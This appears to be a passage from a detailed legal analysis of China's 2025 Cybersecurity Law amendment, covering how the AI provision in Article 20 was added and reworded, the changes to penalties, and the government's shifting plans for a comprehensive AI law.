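The committee reported that some Standing Committee members, localities and members of the public had asked for the law to respond to the rapid development of AI by supporting innovation and by strengthening infrastructure and risk prevention. It did not name these members or localities, or give their number. The committee listed government departments among those who wanted changes to the penalties, but not among those who made this request. Nothing in its report suggests that the CAC requested the AI article.

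Wang Xiang, the Legislative Affairs Commission's spokesman, publicly explained the reasons for the article on AI on 23 October. China Daily's *Nation to update cyber law to strengthen AI oversight* (2025) reports that he praised AI for leading a new industrial transformation but said it had also brought new challenges to cybersecurity. He presented the article as a way to balance development and security. In its report on the second reading, Xinhua wrote that China had 515 million users of generative AI in June 2025, twice as many as six months earlier.

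These are good reasons for a law on AI, but they applied equally on 8 September, when the bill had nothing on the subject. The article on AI was added because people asked for it while a suitable bill was under consideration.

### Party leadership, personal information and penalties

Some Standing Committee members wanted the law's guiding principles to include Xi Jinping's thinking on building China into a "cyber power". The committee wrote a new Article 3, which requires cybersecurity work to uphold the leadership of the Communist Party, follow the "holistic" approach to national security, Xi's broad concept of what security covers, and coordinate development with security. The article gives companies no new duties, and no penalty refers to it. On the same day, as Changhao describes, the Standing Committee also wrote a larger role for the Party into two statutes on neighbourhood committees.

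Some members also wanted closer alignment with the Civil Code and the Personal Information Protection Law. A new paragraph in Article 42 requires network operators to comply with both when they handle personal information. Operators were already bound by those statutes, so the paragraph mostly restates existing obligations.

The committee raised the fines for selling critical network equipment or security products without the required certification or testing. This probably explains the increase from three times the unlawful gains in the March draft to five times in the adopted law. In serious cases, the authorities can now also suspend the seller's business or revoke its licence. The committee also made clear that the police should use other laws to punish people who steal or illegally sell personal information without committing a crime.

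In the third change, which could affect companies the most, the committee deleted the word "may" from the second paragraph of Article 7 of the bill. Under the earlier wording, the authorities "may" suspend a business, close its websites or apps, or revoke its licences. Article 7 was almost certainly the article on prohibited online content, which is item 11 in the adopted amendment. The first four items of the amendment appear to have been added after the first reading, and without them this article would be item 7.

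In CSET's translation of the adopted law, the content rule is now Article 69. If a platform's failure to remove prohibited material has exceptionally severe effects, the authorities can no longer impose only a fine of up to 10 million yuan. They must also order a suspension, closure or revocation. Geopolitechs's English version of the adopted text still has "may" for these orders, which does not fit the committee's report. A platform with a turnover of 10 billion yuan takes in about 27 million yuan a day, so a one-day closure would cost it more in revenue than the maximum fine.

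The article on foreign actors is not on the committee's list of main changes, so its broader wording was probably already in the September bill. As the Library of Congress's *China* (2026) explains, the new Article 77 makes people and organisations abroad liable for any activity that endangers China's cybersecurity, and only sanctions such as freezing assets still require the activity to have had grave consequences.

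The list also leaves out leniency. The adopted Article 73 applies the grounds for lighter or waived penalties in the Administrative Penalty Law and contains none of its own. A company that followed the rules and was attacked anyway must therefore rely on that law for leniency. The adopted article also omits the March draft's instruction that the authorities write benchmarks for their penalties.

The amendment renumbered the article on hacking and helping hackers but kept its penalties, which ARTICLE 19 had feared would change. Security researchers have more reason to worry about Article 65, which covers people who publish information about vulnerabilities in breach of state rules. The fine can reach 10 million yuan if the publication leads to the most severe level of damage.

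### The wording of Article 20

The AI article changed again between the committee's report of 24 October and the vote four days later. Geopolitechs and CSET translate some of the same Chinese phrases differently, so the table uses one English wording for each phrase.

| Subject | Committee's report, 24 October | Article 20 as adopted, 28 October |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Support basic AI research and work on key technologies such as algorithms | Same |
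| Infrastructure | Advance infrastructure such as training data and computing power | Same |
| Ethics | Improve ethical norms for AI | Same |
| Risks | Strengthen monitoring and assessment of safety risks | Strengthen monitoring and assessment of risks |
| Supervision | Innovate and strengthen AI safety supervision | Strengthen safety supervision |
| Aim | Promote the healthy development of AI | Promote the application and healthy development of AI |
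| AI for cybersecurity | Nothing | Support new approaches to managing cybersecurity, and the use of AI and other new technologies for protection |

The earlier wording would have committed the state to finding new ways of supervising AI, while the adopted wording commits it only to stronger supervision, which could mean more of what regulators already do. The addition of "application" means the state now promotes the use of AI as well as its development. Together the two edits move the article slightly towards promotion, though neither changes what a company must do.

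The Chinese word for "safety" in the table, *anquan* (安全), also means "security". Geopolitechs translates the phrase on supervision as "safety supervision" and CSET as "security supervision". The Chinese text allows both translations, but the first suggests checking whether AI systems behave harmfully, and the second suggests checking whether attackers can break into them.

The second paragraph of Article 20, on using AI for cybersecurity, comes from the second paragraph of the old Article 18, which already had the state supporting new methods of managing cybersecurity and the use of new network technologies for protection. The amendment deleted that paragraph and moved its commitment to Article 20, which names AI as an example of the technologies. The rest of the old Article 18, on data technologies and the opening of public data, is now Article 19. The word "innovate" therefore disappeared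 from the wording on AI supervision, but the law still supports innovation in managing cybersecurity.

The committee's report of 24 October has the earlier wording, so it cannot explain these edits. The committee's further report of 27 October, which NPC Observer lists among the documents, covers that last stage. The new article's second paragraph could be slightly older than the other edits, since the committee may have quoted only the main part of the article in its first report.

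### What Article 20 does in law

Wang Xiang called the article a "provision of principle" (原则性规定) at the press conference, according to CCTV News. The adopted text fits that description. The state is the subject of both paragraphs, and the verbs are "supports", "advances", "improves", "strengthens" and "promotes". The article is in the law's second chapter with other promises of state support, such as help for cybersecurity training, while network operators' main security duties begin in the third chapter. The liability provisions, Articles 61 to 75, do not refer to Article 20, and the law's definitions do not include AI.

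A company that releases a chatbot without testing it for dangerous behaviour does not breach Article 20, because the article imposes no duties on companies. If the company also neglects its basic security and hackers steal its users' conversations, it faces the fines in Article 61 like any other network operator, and it would face them even without Article 20.

Many accounts of the amendment give AI more prominence than this. China Daily (2025) ran the headline *AI support at heart of cybersecurity revision*, although ten of the amendment's fourteen items concern legal liability. An official from the CAC's legal bureau told Jin Xin (2026), who wrote about the law on the news site Huanqiu, that the amendment set out measures to support AI development as well as safety rules. That description is generous, because the text on AI contains goals but no specific measures. Zhao Peng, a professor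 at China University of Political Science and Law, made a more modest claim to Jin. He thought the change showed the legislature's position that the state should encourage the technology and also help it enter society smoothly, to protect the people whose rights it affects.

Some lawyers expect Article 20 to matter mainly through later rules. Zhang Yanlai, director of the Zhejiang Kenting Law Firm, considers it a legal foundation for future AI safety regulations, according to a summary accompanying Caixin's *China Amends Cybersecurity Law to Add First-Ever AI Clause* (2025). Inside Privacy's *China amends cybersecurity law and incident reporting regime* describes Article 20 as a signal of strategic intent with no means of implementation, but adds that more specific regulations or technical standards are likely to follow.

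The two readings are compatible, but "legal foundation" has a weaker and a stronger sense. The phrase is right in the weaker sense, because a regulator that writes rules on AI risk assessment can now cite a statute in which the legislature endorsed that aim. But Article 20 does not require anyone to write those rules, while other articles of the same law do assign rule-making. Under Article 33, the State Council must define critical information infrastructure and set out how to protect it. Under Article 39, the CAC and other departments must write the measures for assessing data transfers abroad. Article 20 names no agency and sets no deadline. A regulator that wanted to fine AI developers for skipping a risk assessment would have to rely on other provisions for both the duty and the penalty.

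### The plans for a separate AI law

That duty and penalty could have come from a separate AI law, which the government had planned for two years. The State Council's *《国务院2023年度立法工作计划》明确的立法项目及负责起草的单位* (2023), the project list for that year's legislative plan, included a draft AI law among the bills in preparation but named no agency to draft it. A shorter list named a drafting agency for each of the 17 bills that the State Council expected to submit to the legislature. The 2024 plan again listed the AI law as a preparatory project, according to Geopolitechs (2024).

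The State Council's project list for 2025, with 16 bills for submission and another 25 in preparation, no longer includes an AI law. Caixin reports that the plan instead referred to legislative work for the "healthy development" of AI, which did not commit the government to a single statute.

The Standing Committee's 2025 plan also used the phrase "healthy development". It listed the Cybersecurity Law amendment among 23 bills due for a first reading, and legislation on the healthy development of AI as a separate, preparatory project for the relevant bodies to research and draft. By October, the Standing Committee had added a short statement on AI to the amendment, with "healthy development" as one of its aims, while the separate AI legislation remained unfinished.

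Zhang thought that adding AI clauses to existing laws was more practical while a comprehensive law was not ready. Caixin went further, describing the amendment as part of a strategic shift from a single AI law towards a more flexible approach. The 2025 plans support this interpretation, but events in 2026 complicate it.

The Standing Committee's 2026 plan, which its leaders revised in April, still lists AI only among the preparatory projects, not among the 34 bills for deliberation. Global Times (2026) reported in March that the Standing Committee had promised more research on AI legislation in its annual work report. Xu Anbiao, a Standing Committee member, told the newspaper that the subject was difficult for every country and required a balance between regulation and protection.

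The government then returned to the idea of a broad law. MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026) reports that in May the State Council planned to speed up "comprehensive" AI legislation and improve the rules on data, computing power and algorithms, all of which Article 20 mentions. Huanqiu reported that month that Wu Zeng, a vice-minister of justice, had promised faster research on a comprehensive law for the healthy development of AI.

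So the State Council had not given up on a comprehensive AI law. It may have only postponed one, with Article 20 filling part of the gap. But even accelerated research is an early stage of lawmaking, and the legislature's plan gave no date for a first reading. The plan does let the Standing Committee schedule other bills needed to carry out Party decisions, so an AI law could arrive sooner than its place on the list suggests.

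### Adoption and entry into force

The Standing Committee adopted the amendment on 28 October, the last day of a session in which it reviewed ten bills. Presidential Order No. 61 promulgated the amendment the same day. Companies had about nine weeks to prepare before it took effect on 1 January 2026, compared with almost seven months for the original law in 2016 and 2017. The shorter period was easier to justify because most of their duties stayed the same.

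The final article of the amended law still gives 1 June 2017 as the date of entry into force, which is when the original statute took effect. The January date for the amendments comes from the Standing Committee's decision to amend the law.

In his January article, Jin described a recent case against a Beijing company whose app collected information about which other apps its users installed and removed, even when they were not using it. The app also used an unnecessary storage permission for features such as uploading an AI-generated profile picture. Although the case was an early example of enforcement involving AI, it had little to do with Article 20. Jin did not present it as an application of the amended text, and the conduct probably came before that text took effect. Under the amended law, Article 43, which bans collecting personal information unrelated to a service, would cover the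 data collection. For the penalty, Article 71 refers the authorities to other laws, chiefly the Personal Information Protection Law.
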